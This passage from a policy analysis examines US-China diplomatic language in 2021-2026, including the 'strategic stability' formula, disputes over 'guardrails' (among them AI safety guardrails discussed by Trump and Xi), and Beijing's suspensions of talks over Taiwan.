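Beijing came closer to having such a text in May 2026. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's readout, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), the two presidents agreed on a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Xi defined this as a relationship in which cooperation is the mainstay, competition stays "within proper limits", differences are manageable and both sides can expect peace. The definition does not mention Taiwan, but later in the readout Xi called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries and said that mishandling it would put the entire relationship "in great jeopardy".

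The White House published its own version three days later. Both governments endorsed a constructive relationship of strategic stability, but each added a meaning that suited it. The White House version, as quoted in Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), added "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". Neither "fairness" nor "reciprocity" appears in the Chinese readout of the talks. Both are staples of Trump's trade policy, and he called the tariffs he imposed on most of the world in 2025 "reciprocal". *Trump and Xi Find Areas of Common Ground*, an editorial from the US government's international broadcaster, VOA, presented the understanding as good news for "businesses and consumers".

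It is unclear whether the phrase came from Washington or Beijing. Junmin Wang, a sociologist contributing to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, says that the US government had adopted "strategic stability" in February 2026 and that "constructive" was an incremental update. In arms control, "strategic stability" has long meant a situation in which neither nuclear power has a reason to strike first. Other analysts treat the formula as Chinese. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* calls it a fresh Chinese attempt to frame the relationship, covering politics and economics as much as military power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) was surprised that Trump accepted it, but said only that the two sides had agreed to "some version" of Beijing's proposal. These accounts are compatible if Beijing took a term that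 Washington already used for reducing military risk and extended it to the rest of the relationship.

Zongyuan Zoe Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, compares the two governments' texts and finds that Washington and Beijing mean different things by "strategic stability." For Washington, it meant keeping competition calm enough to deliver trade deals, and the White House called two new boards for trade and investment the "cornerstone" of the agreement. Wang Yi said it also required respect for China's core interests and development path, and rested on the three joint communiqués. The White House fact sheet did not mention Taiwan.

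Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) opens with an agreement, made during Xi's state visit to Washington in September, to build the relationship "on the basis of respect, fairness, and reciprocity". This is the only one of the eight items that contains a quotation, which suggests that the two sides had settled the wording. The two presidents reached the agreement over tea at the White House on the last day of the visit, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026). Afterwards, at the National Archives, Xi said that relations would grow steadily if the two countries recognized and respected their differences. His remark was much more positive than the oasis statement, but it also made the future of the relationship depend on respect.

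Yew presents "respect" as a word that Xi had wanted from Washington for more than a decade. But according to the Chinese ministry, Biden had already reaffirmed at Lima seven guiding principles that began with "treating each other with respect". In 2026, Xi gained a place for the word in the main description of the relationship, agreed with the president himself.

Wang explained "respect", "fairness" and "reciprocity" to reporters the next day. According to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), respect covers each country's sovereignty and territorial integrity, social system and development path, and core interests and major concerns. Much of this repeats what Xi told Biden in 2021. Fairness means settling differences through consultation and not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage". Reciprocity, which an American trade negotiator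 is more likely to associate with tariff rates, means that neither country stands above the other or bullies it, and that each side's concerns receive equal attention.

Set beside the earlier versions, Wang's definitions restate most of what Beijing has asked for since Tianjin.

| Subject | Tianjin, July 2021 | Lima, November 2024 | Wang's definitions, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan and other territory | Do not infringe China's sovereignty or territorial integrity | Red line: the Taiwan question | Respect for sovereignty and territorial integrity |
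| Political system | Do not challenge, slander or try to subvert it | Red line: China's path and system | Respect for each side's social system and path |
| Human rights | Not separate; Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong come under sovereignty | Red line: democracy and human rights | Not separate |
| Economy and technology | Do not obstruct China's development | Red line: the right to development | Fairness: no "unilateral absolute advantage" |

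Diao Daming, a scholar at Renmin University, told Global Times that the new wording was consistent with China's long-standing three principles and "inherits" them (Wang Qi, *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*, 2026). If that is also the official view, Beijing believes Trump accepted in 2026 roughly what Washington had avoided accepting since 2013.

Washington has accepted the word "respect" but has not visibly accepted Beijing's definition of it. The title of the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), keeps the American terms "fair" and "reciprocal" but drops the Chinese term "respect". The title alone is weak evidence, but the fact sheet also does not mention Taiwan, as in May, while the Chinese readout does, as Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026)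 reported. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States "does not support" Taiwan independence, which falls short of Xi's request to Biden at Lima that the United States oppose independence and support reunification.

Wang has published a definition of mutual respect, and the White House has not published its own. When the two governments next argue about what they agreed in September, Beijing will be able to quote Wang's definition, and American officials will have to explain that they meant something else.

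### Courtesy or open-ended demand

One can reasonably argue that the language of respect matters little. Governments routinely promise to respect one another, and much of Wang's definition repeats the sovereign equality that both countries accepted when they joined the United Nations. Trump uses the word freely. In the Chinese account of the May talks, he professes "tremendous respect" for Xi and the Chinese people, and says that the American executives traveling with him "respect and value China". The list of outcomes opens with respect, fairness and reciprocity, and also includes two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta. If flattering language does Washington no harm and makes Beijing easier to deal with, refusing it would be rather petty. The United States accepted stronger language in 1972 and kept selling arms to Taiwan.

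The argument against this formula is that "core interests and major concerns" has no clear limit. There is a rough list of core interests but none of major concerns, which in Tianjin ranged from Taiwan to rejected student visas. China decides what concerns it and whether the United States has shown enough respect for it, so Washington can never be sure that it has complied. China's demands could also grow. A government that stopped arms sales to Taiwan would still not have met the request to support reunification.

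At his September briefing, Wang defined fairness in general terms, then said that the United States should treat Chinese companies fairly. In Shenzhen in November, Xi applied the formula to functional cooperation too. He said that joint work on drugs, the return of illegal immigrants and online fraud could deepen "based on respect, fairness, and reciprocity", Xinhua reported. He did not threaten to end any of this work, but if one of these programs stalls, Chinese officials can now say that the United States has not kept to the agreed basis for it.

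In principle, Washington could use the formula too. American officials could call fentanyl a major concern and cite Beijing's promise that each side's concerns receive equal attention. Wang seems to have anticipated this, because in the same briefing he said that China had not caused the fentanyl problem and was helping out of "utmost goodwill", which implies that China does not owe the help. According to Brookings, Trump has shown notable deference to Xi's concerns and received a more guarded response, which suggests that the United States has so far gained less than China from mutual respect.

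On the texts alone, the second reading is stronger. For years, Chinese officials have defined "respect" in specific political terms, which include things that no American government has agreed to. But Beijing alone judges whether its demand has been met, so it can say so whenever it likes. Wang said in September that the two presidents had fostered a pattern of "mutual respect and sincerity", and called this the most valuable strategic asset in the relationship. Nine months earlier, the same American president had announced the record arms package for Taiwan. Either Beijing accepted his decision to hold back the next package as sufficient respect, or it wanted a good summit and chose not to make an issue of the record one, much as Solomon would have expected.

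The two governments agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the new relationship, which is supposed to add details to the principles. If the plan lists only meetings, channels and dates, "respect" will have required very little of Washington. If it specifies what each side must refrain from doing over Taiwan or technology, Beijing would have an American commitment specific enough that a breach would be clear, which the 2013 formula never provided.

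## Why Beijing objected to American guardrails

The Biden administration wanted meetings and communication channels with Beijing far more than agreed principles. It called these meetings and channels guardrails, after the barriers that keep cars on the road. When Biden and Xi spoke by video in November 2021, Biden said the two countries needed "commonsense guardrails" to keep their competition from turning into conflict. Blinken also spoke of putting a floor under the relationship. The administration did not plan to compete less, and Zhao described its policy as avoiding conflict while "dialing up" the competition.

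The term "guardrails" covered calls between the two leaders, telephone lines between the armed forces, and rules for ships and aircraft that meet at sea or in the air. Most of these arrangements predated the Biden administration. The two militaries had held talks on maritime safety since 1998 and had shared a defense telephone link since 2008. They agreed on rules for encounters between ships in 2014 and between aircraft in 2015. Biden's officials mainly wanted Beijing to use these existing arrangements. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy at the White House, complained in 2021 that the few times Americans had tried the hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin.

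Guardrails are functional cooperation on military safety. Unlike climate projects, which can wait until relations improve, guardrails such as hotlines are most useful when relations are at their worst. If Beijing were to exempt any issue from its general position, military safety would be the obvious choice.

### Qin Gang's answer

At Qin Gang's first press conference as foreign minister, on March 7, 2023, an NBC reporter asked him whether a healthy relationship with the United States was still possible, and whether he had considered America's core interests as well as China's. In the full Chinese and English text on a Peking University website, Qin does not address the question about American interests. He compares the rivalry to an Olympic race in which one runner keeps trying to trip the other instead of trying to run faster.

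He said the American proposal for guardrails meant in practice that China "should not respond in words or action when slandered or attacked", which was "just impossible". He added that if the United States did not brake and kept speeding down the wrong path, "no amount of guardrails can prevent derailing", and conflict would surely follow.

The Chinese original is more colloquial, using a stock phrase for someone who does not hit back when hit or answer back when scolded. Global Times' *The course of China-US relations should be set by the two peoples* (2023) shortened this to "China must not fight back", which omits the scolding and makes Qin seem to be talking only about force. It is also unclear what kind of vehicle Qin meant, because in Chinese it both leaves the rails and overturns.

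Qin probably chose these words carefully. The Cyprus Mail reported that journalists had submitted their questions in advance. The day before, Xi had also accused Western countries led by the United States of containing, encircling and suppressing China, so his foreign minister was expanding on the president's message.

Taken literally, Qin's description of the American proposal is wrong. A hotline does not stop China from protesting, imposing sanctions or sending ships, and the rules for encounters at sea only call for crews to keep their distance and signal their intentions. But he may have been thinking of how Washington would use the idea in an argument. If the United States sells weapons to Taiwan and China responds with military exercises, American officials can say that China has broken through the guardrails, and the sale that came first drops out of the discussion. On this reading,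 guardrails limit retaliation more than provocation, and Beijing sees itself as the side that retaliates.

Beijing did not object to the word "guardrail" itself. At Bali, four months before Qin's press conference, Xi told Biden that the basic norms of international relations and the three joint communiqués were the most important "guardrail and safety net" for the relationship. At Lima in 2024, he described the four red lines the same way. In Xi's usage, guardrails mainly restrain the United States, above all over Taiwan.

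Ted Galen Carpenter of the Cato Institute, an American think tank, told Zhao that guardrails are useful only if they are clear and both sides have an equal say in setting them. He thought the proposal did not meet these conditions, because Washington too often chose vague guardrails by itself and expected China to comply. His complaint is narrower than Qin's and easier to satisfy, because the two governments could fix it by negotiating, whereas Qin wanted American policy to change first.

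### Accepting competition

People who propose guardrails for a competition assume it will continue, and Chinese officials disputed that assumption. Wang had said in 2021 that China had no intention of competing with the United States. Qin's comparison to a race implies a milder position, since complaining that one runner trips another suggests that he accepted the race itself. He objected that Washington used the word "competition" for an effort to "contain and suppress China in all respects".

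The White House replied the same day. John Kirby, a National Security Council spokesperson, said that the United States sought strategic competition with China, not conflict. He was offering reassurance about war, but he repeated the premise that Qin had rejected that morning.

Zhao reported that around the same time, two senior diplomats at the Chinese embassy in Washington said the priority should be "guidelines" for safe traffic instead of guardrails to prevent accidents. A guardrail helps a driver who has already lost control, while traffic guidelines govern everyday driving. Washington was offering to discuss what happens when American policy goes wrong, but the diplomats were asking to discuss that policy as a whole.

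Beijing may have refused guardrails because it feared that a formal agreement to manage competition would commit it to the American description of the relationship. Chinese negotiators attach great weight to general principles and quote them for decades, so they would naturally be wary of signing someone else's. This explains the refusal better than Beijing's rejection of the premise does, since a country that thinks its rival is hostile has more reason than most to want guardrails.

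Xi has since accepted a good deal of what Qin disputed. His definition of the constructive relationship of strategic stability, adopted in May 2026, allows competition "within proper limits". Biden could have said much the same. The main difference is that China helped write the new formula, which puts cooperation first. This suggests that this part of the objection was always largely about who defines the relationship.

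### Seat belts and speeding

Beijing also objected that guardrails could encourage the United States to take more risks, just as a seat belt may make a driver feel safe enough to speed. If hotlines and rules make a close encounter less likely to end in disaster, the United States may send more ships and aircraft toward China's coast. American forces patrol near China far more than Chinese forces patrol near the United States, so by this argument the Americans get most of the benefit.

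Douglas Paal of the Carnegie Endowment told Zhao that Beijing appeared to see guardrails as a way to enable American behavior that China does not or cannot accept. This was Paal's inference, and Qin did not say it at his press conference.

China's defense minister, Li Shangfu, came nearer to saying it himself at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Singapore, on June 4, 2023. The day before, a Chinese warship had cut across the bow of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait, passing about 150 yards ahead of it. Asked about such incidents, Li said that they happened near China and not near other countries, and that the best way to prevent them was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away. "Mind your own business," he said. He also accused the United States of using freedom of navigation as a pretext for "hegemony of navigation". If the patrols themselves are the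 offense, a rule that makes them safer helps the offender. (Li had a grievance of his own. He was under American sanctions over arms purchases from Russia, and he refused to hold a formal meeting with Austin at the conference.)

The argument holds only if American behavior changes substantially. Suppose, for illustration, that the two navies meet at close quarters 100 times a year, and that each meeting has a one in 1,000 chance of ending in a collision. That makes one collision every ten years on average. If better rules halve the risk of each meeting, collisions would become more frequent only if the United States more than doubled the number of meetings. A few extra patrols would annoy Beijing, but collisions would still be less likely than without the rules.

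Research on actual seat belts mostly goes against the analogy. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers in safer cars took more risks, which canceled out much of the benefit. But when Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied American seat-belt laws in 2003, they found that belts saved lives and saw no significant sign that people who wore them drove more dangerously.

A closer comparison is the agreement on incidents at sea that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, after years of collisions and near misses. Sean Lynn-Jones, a political scientist who reviewed its record in 1985, judged it a quiet success that had made dangerous encounters less common. But deliberate challenges continued. In 1988 two American warships sailed through Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed, to assert a right of passage, and Soviet ships bumped them on purpose. So Beijing is right that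 safety rules will not keep the US Navy away. But the example doesn't show that such rules attract it, since the Americans had also challenged maritime claims of this kind before 1972.

Beijing's decision to cut several military channels in August 2022 provides a rough test of whether those channels encouraged American patrols. If they did, the patrols should have declined afterwards. Two American cruisers sailed through the Taiwan Strait later that month, and the destroyer that a Chinese warship cut off in June 2023 was making the same passage. This is far from conclusive, since Washington may have kept sailing to show that it would not be intimidated. In October 2023 the Pentagon said that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky intercepts of American planes in two years, more than in the previous decade. The Pentagon has an interest in reporting a high count, but if it is roughly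 right, Chinese pilots were taking more risks in a period when the guardrails were at their weakest.

A harsher version of the argument fits the evidence better. Thomas Schelling, who wrote about bargaining under the threat of nuclear war, described "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which a government deters an opponent by letting a situation become dangerous enough that neither side fully controls it. China may want American captains to feel unsafe near its coast, because fear of an accident is one of the few things that could persuade Washington to send fewer ships. Beijing would then have good reason to refuse guardrails even if they never encouraged Americans to take more risks, and good reason not to explain this in public.

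### Brakes and barriers

In his remark about brakes, Qin made a different complaint, that guardrails address the effects of American policy without changing the policy. Later in the same press conference, he asked why the United States told China not to provide weapons to Russia while it kept selling weapons to Taiwan, in his view violating the 1982 communiqué. In May he told the American ambassador that Washington "should not talk about communication while continuously suppressing and containing China". Qin was applying issue linkage to crisis communication, where it is hardest to defend.

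Beijing's position is hard to defend because some crises start by accident. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot and forcing the Americans to land on the island. A country can consider such surveillance flights illegitimate and still want its own pilots to survive them. If a collision escalated, it would also harm both countries economically and militarily, whichever had the better complaint.

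Before he mentioned guardrails, Qin told the NBC reporter that the balloon was "an accident caused by force majeure", and that the United States had overreacted and created a crisis that could have been avoided. Washington said that the balloon was for spying. But if Qin's account is true, the balloon is the kind of case that guardrails are for, and his government had declined the phone call in which it could have told the Pentagon so directly.

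By May, Qin was asking for something very similar to guardrails under another name. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary, he told the ambassador that preventing "any unexpected incidents" should be the most fundamental consensus between the two countries and a bottom line for both. He wanted them to handle such incidents in a "calm, professional, and pragmatic" way. An American official could have used the same words to argue for a hotline. Qin seems to have wanted protection from such incidents without accepting that Washington could have it while keeping its other policies unchanged.

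Washington could brake and also agree to guardrails with Beijing. Qin could reply that putting up the guardrails first removes some of the pressure on Washington to slow down. This is a reasonable bargaining position for a government that wants arms sales to stop, but it depends on keeping the danger high enough to worry Washington.

Several of the Americans Zhao interviewed had some sympathy with Qin, as might be expected in a Chinese state newspaper. Stephen Roach of Yale Law School said that guardrails without some restoration of trust were "a recipe for failure". He suggested starting with small steps, such as reopening consulates and relaxing visa rules, which might lead in time to guardrails that both sides accepted. Chas Freeman, who had interpreted for Nixon in China in 1972, blamed hostile comments from Congress and what he saw as diplomatic paralysis in the Biden administration.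 Paal thought the two governments should restart the working groups that had brought some stability in Biden's first year.

Later events supported Paal's view. In November 2023, after Xi met Biden in California, Beijing agreed to resume the military channels it had cut. By then it had removed both Qin and Li from office, for reasons it never fully explained. The United States had not stopped its arms sales or patrols, and the two countries had built little trust during a year in which they argued over a balloon. If China had refused guardrails mainly because it considered it unfair to ask for them while the arms sales and patrols continued, it would probably have kept refusing. More likely, Beijing had decided that the channels were useful, or was willing to reopen them for the sake of a successful summit.

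### Guardrails for AI

In 2026 Trump began using the word "guardrails" with Xi to mean limits or safety measures on AI systems, such as tests that a developer must run before releasing a model. Qin had objected to guardrails on the relationship, which concern what the two governments do to each other, so his objection is not evidence that Beijing opposes AI safety rules.

The AI incident channel deals with accidents involving AI, but it works like a military hotline, since one government uses it to warn the other before a misunderstanding grows. Qin's complaint about talking while the pressure continues would apply to it quite well. Beijing still agreed to the channel in September 2026, while disputes over Taiwan and technology remained open, though by then it had obtained wording it liked for the overall relationship.

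Trump has been more reluctant than Xi about AI guardrails. He sounded relaxed about them after the Beijing summit in May, when he told reporters on Air Force One that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". Asked which ones, he said "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). By September he was less receptive. On the morning of his talks with Xi in Washington, he wrote that superintelligence, his preferred name for AI, would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was China's position too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), which quotes the post.

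Five days later, after Xi had left, Trump said he did not want to work with him on governing AI because it would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals. He said the United States was ahead of every other country in AI and he wanted it to stay ahead, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. He had also described the Justice Department as an existing guardrail, but the department's power to prosecute people after a harm has occurred is different from testing a model before its release.

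Trump's reasoning is nearly the reverse of the seat-belt argument. Chinese critics suspected that guardrails would favor the stronger side. Trump thinks the United States is the stronger side in AI, and he feared that guardrails would hold it back. Both can be right, because "guardrails" covers two kinds of measure. Some, such as a hotline, make a risky activity safer without reducing it, which benefits whichever side does more of it. Limits on what companies may build reduce the activity itself, so they restrict the leader most. Beijing's interest in AI guardrails therefore does not prove goodwill, since a country that is somewhat behind has less to lose from such limits.

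### "Minimum guardrails" at Shenzhen

On November 19, 2026, news reports, including BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), said that Trump and Xi had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI at their meeting in Shenzhen. The reports were based on an interview Trump gave to NBC that day. According to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), which cites Reuters, Trump said that he and Xi think having guardrails, at least at a minimal level, is positive. Asked what he meant by a minimal level, he replied that they had not gone into definitions.

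Trump reported a shared opinion, but the headline presented it as an agreement. Two leaders can both favor guardrails without having agreed on any. The exact wording of "minimum guardrails" is also uncertain, because the English in BigGo Finance and the Danish in B.T. differ slightly, and one or both may have been translated from another language.

Xinhua's English account of the meeting does not use the word "guardrails". In the Chinese embassy's account, Xi calls for closer communication and coordination to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) notes that the embassy's account contains no specific new rules. The omission does not prove that Trump invented the exchange, since Chinese summaries leave out a great deal and what he described is compatible with what Xi asked for,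 but it does mean that Beijing has not committed itself to the phrase. In September, the White House had similarly claimed that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Chinese statements have continued to use "artificial intelligence".

Before meeting Xi that day, Trump also told the Asia-Pacific leaders' gathering in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI, though the technology's harmful aspects needed careful management. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented the two presidents as opponents on the issue. But in a Fox News interview the same day, Trump said that both of them favored regulation, and Nieuws.nl's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels* (2026),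 a Dutch agency report, reported him as saying that they were aiming for moderate rules. These remarks are consistent if Trump would accept a few limits worked out with Xi but no international regulator. He may also not have settled on a view.

His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific on November 10, when he said he expected the US–China AI dialogue to include exchanges on how to evaluate and test advanced models before their release and how to keep human judgment in command of the technology. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) set these plans beside Trump's reluctance in September to add new guardrails. The two positions are compatible because exchanging test methods would not oblige any company to run the tests.

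The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is the closest thing to an AI guardrail in any account of the meeting. It is much broader than the 2024 Lima agreement between Xi and Biden that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that an officer switches the system on. The Chinese embassy's phrase about human control fits either reading and does not mention the military.

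## Suspending talks over Taiwan

Beijing has enforced its position by suspending talks, most openly over Taiwan. Most cases since 2008 have followed roughly the same course. The United States approves a weapons sale to the island, or an important American visits it, and within days or weeks Beijing suspends some talks and blames Washington. American officials then spend months asking to resume them. The talks usually resume around a meeting of the two presidents or after a new American administration takes office, even though Washington is still selling weapons to Taiwan.

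### The eight measures of August 2022

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, landed in Taipei on August 2, 2022, the first Speaker to visit since Newt Gingrich in 1997. President Biden had said publicly that the American military thought the trip was a bad idea, but a Speaker does not take orders from the president. Beijing held the US government responsible anyway. Chinese forces began live-fire exercises around the island the day after she left, and on August 5 the Foreign Ministry announced which talks it was stopping.

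The full text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), runs to about a hundred words. Beijing cancelled three military channels:

- talks between theater commanders, the officers who would direct any fighting in the region
- the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, a regular meeting of officials from the two defense ministries
- meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, where officers go over recent close encounters at sea and in the air

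It suspended five kinds of civilian work:

- the repatriation of illegal immigrants
- legal assistance in criminal matters
- cooperation against transnational crime
- counternarcotics cooperation
- talks on climate change

"Cancelling" talks may not have been much more final than "suspending" them. In a second English version, published in *ITOW* (2022) by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research center, Beijing cancels "the phone call" between theater leaders and "the working meeting" between the defense ministries. On that reading, Beijing called off particular events and left itself free to schedule others. All three military channels eventually returned, two of them before deportation flights did.

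The ministry gave a single reason, that Pelosi had gone to Taiwan "in disregard of China's strong opposition and serious representations". It did not say what would restart the talks, and it did not ask for an apology or a promise that no future Speaker would go. This left Beijing free to end the suspension whenever it liked, but gave Washington no specific demand to meet.

The list of suspended talks did not include trade, finance or the telephone link between the two defense ministries. Kerry replied that by suspending climate talks Beijing was punishing the world, especially developing countries, rather than the United States. His point about climate was fair, and it would also have applied to the suspended military channels, since a collision at sea could kill sailors on both sides.

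### How the talks came back

Climate talks were the first to resume. When Xi and Biden met in Bali on November 14, 2022, a little over three months after Pelosi's visit, they agreed that their officials would work together again on climate and several other global problems. Kerry and Xie Zhenhua, who were both at the UN climate conference in Egypt, restarted formal talks that week. Eight days after the Bali meeting, Lloyd Austin met China's defense minister, Wei Fenghe, in Cambodia, but Beijing did not restore any of the three military channels it had cancelled.

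The balloon interrupted this recovery in February 2023. Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing over it just before he was due to leave, and American forces shot it down the next day. The United States also calls off meetings to show anger. Blinken made the trip four months later, and Kerry followed in July for the first full round of bilateral climate talks in China since the suspension. Climate talks were therefore off for three months if one counts to the meetings in Egypt, or eleven if one counts to Kerry's visit.

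Kerry left Beijing without a joint statement. He and Xie produced one in November, after four days of talks at the Sunnylands estate in California. In the statement, the two governments started a working group on climate action that they had promised at Glasgow two years earlier, and backed efforts to triple the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030. They also said that their next national climate targets would cover all greenhouse gases, including methane, which China's existing targets did not. They made this progress while Washington was still selling arms to Taiwan.

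The governments published the statement on November 14, 2023. The next day, Xi and Biden met at an estate in Woodside, also in California, and agreed to restore all three cancelled military channels, along with high-level military communication. In its readout, Beijing attached its preferred principle to the resumption, which was to take place "on the basis of equality and respect".

The meetings took longer to arrange. The two countries' top military officers spoke by video in December 2023. The Defense Policy Coordination Talks took place in Washington in January 2024, and the maritime safety meeting in Hawaii in April. The American commander for the Indo-Pacific did not speak to the commander of China's Southern Theater Command until September 2024, ten months after Woodside and 25 months after Beijing cancelled the channel.

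A counternarcotics working group first met in January 2024. In June, the United States sent home 116 Chinese citizens on its first large deportation flight to China since 2018. It is harder to say when legal assistance and joint work against transnational crime resumed, because neither government marked their return with a comparable event.

### Other halts from 2008 to 2026

Beijing had stopped military contacts over Taiwan before. In October 2008 the Bush administration notified Congress of arms sales to Taiwan worth about $6.5 billion, and Beijing called off a series of visits and exchanges. US and Chinese defense officials met again in Beijing the following February, a month after Barack Obama became president.

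In January 2010 the Obama administration announced an arms package for Taiwan worth about $6.4 billion. China again suspended military exchanges, postponed talks on security and arms control, and threatened sanctions against the companies involved. That June it turned down a visit by Robert Gates, the US defense secretary. Gates complained that China was disrupting military relations over what he called "old news", since the United States had been selling arms to Taiwan for decades. Maritime safety talks resumed in October, and Gates visited Beijing in January 2011, a week before President Hu Jintao left for a state visit to Washington.

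China halted talks twice more in 2024, after the Woodside summit was supposed to have repaired the damage. On July 17 the Foreign Ministry said China was holding off on a new round of arms control consultations because the United States kept selling weapons to Taiwan. The two sides had held only one round, in November 2023, and did not hold a second before Biden left office.

In November 2024, Chinese defense minister Dong Jun refused to meet US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin at a regional gathering in Laos. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) reported that it was the first such breakdown in a year. Beijing blamed US arms sales to Taiwan, and Washington had approved one worth about $2 billion the month before. Xi had met Biden in Lima days earlier, so a summit does not guarantee that even the next scheduled meeting will happen. But Austin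 had two months left in office, so Beijing gave up very little by refusing to see him. Dong spoke to Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, by video in September 2025 and met him in Malaysia that fall, just after Trump and Xi had met in South Korea.

Beijing does not seem to have formally suspended any further talks because of Taiwan in 2025 or 2026. The nearest case is a visit to China by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, which never took place. After the Trump administration announced a record arms package for Taiwan in December 2025, Beijing sanctioned American defense companies and held large exercises around the island, but published no list of cancelled talks. It did break off discussions about Colby's visit, according to the Financial Times article *Pentagon official's Beijing visit in doubt over $14bn US arms package*. When Colby tried again for the summer of 2026, Chinese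 officials signaled they could not approve a visit until Trump decided what to do about the next arms package.

This account rests on unnamed sources. The Chinese embassy told the Financial Times that it was "not familiar" with the situation, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story, according to The Standard's *Pentagon officials Beijing visit in doubt over 14 billion US arms package*. Later reporting is consistent with the account. In August, according to a Politico report relayed by the Russian state news site Vesti, Colby had been seeking an invitation for months without success and had asked colleagues to raise it with Chinese officials. He particularly wanted to speak at China's National Defense University.

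If Beijing did withhold Colby's visit over Taiwan, it let other military contacts continue. Hegseth went to Beijing with Trump in May 2026, the first visit to China by a US defense secretary since 2018. In September the two governments were discussing better military communication channels, according to The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026). A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on November 2 and 3, and a Chinese Defense Ministry spokesperson said afterward that the two militaries were keeping up dialogues "at different levels", according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*.

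The table counts months from each halt to the first comparable meeting or exchange.

| Halt | Trigger | Channel | Months | What reopened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2008 | Arms sales of about $6.5 billion | Military exchanges | Nearly 5 | New US administration |
| January 2010 | Arms sales of about $6.4 billion | Military exchanges | About 8 | Approach of Hu's state visit |
| August 2022 | Pelosi's visit | Climate talks | 3 (Egypt) or 11 (Kerry in Beijing) | Bali summit, then the thaw of summer 2023 |
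| August 2022 | Pelosi's visit | Defense Policy Coordination Talks | 17 | Woodside summit |
| August 2022 | Pelosi's visit | Maritime safety meetings | 20 | Woodside summit |
| August 2022 | Pelosi's visit | Theater commanders' talks | 25 | Woodside summit |
| August 2022 | Pelosi's visit | Counternarcotics | Nearly 18 | Woodside summit |
| August 2022 | Pelosi's visit | Repatriation of immigrants | About 23 (first large flight) | Contacts after Woodside |
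| August 2022 | Pelosi's visit | Criminal legal assistance; transnational crime | No clear date | Unclear |
| July 2024 | Continuing arms sales | Arms control consultations | More than 6 | Still stopped when Biden left office |
| November 2024 | Continuing arms sales | Defense ministers' meeting | Nearly 10 (video call) | New US administration |
| December 2025 (reported) | Record $11.1 billion arms package | Colby's proposed visit | At least 7 | No invitation by August 2026 |

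### What the suspensions achieved

Beijing stops military talks far more often than anything else. It halted some form of military contact on five of the six occasions in the table, and on the other, in July 2024, it halted talks on nuclear arms. It has stopped climate and police work over Taiwan only once, after Pelosi's unusual visit, even though the oasis statement was about climate.

Beijing has some obvious reasons to choose military talks. The Pentagon helps arrange the arms sales, so suspending its meetings looks like a direct reply. The talks also matter more to Washington, which has sought them for years, and no Chinese exporter or investor loses money when they stop. If Beijing thinks fear of an accident might keep American ships away from its coast, it may see no harm in losing a safety meeting.

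The table includes only disputes that led to a halt, so it makes suspension look more automatic than it is. In 2019 the first Trump administration approved the sale of 66 new F-16 fighters to Taiwan for about $8 billion, more than either of the packages that had led Beijing to stop military exchanges in 2008 and 2010. China threatened sanctions against the companies, but the two defense ministers still met that November. American officials could not have predicted from the size of an arms sale whether Beijing would suspend talks.

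The suspensions did little to change American policy on Taiwan. Another congressional delegation arrived in Taipei less than two weeks after Pelosi left, and in September 2022 the Biden administration approved a further $1.1 billion in arms sales. However, the next Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California in April 2023 instead of flying to Taipei. The choice of venue was probably a concession to Chinese anger, but the missiles China had fired around the island are at least as likely to explain it as the cancelled talks.

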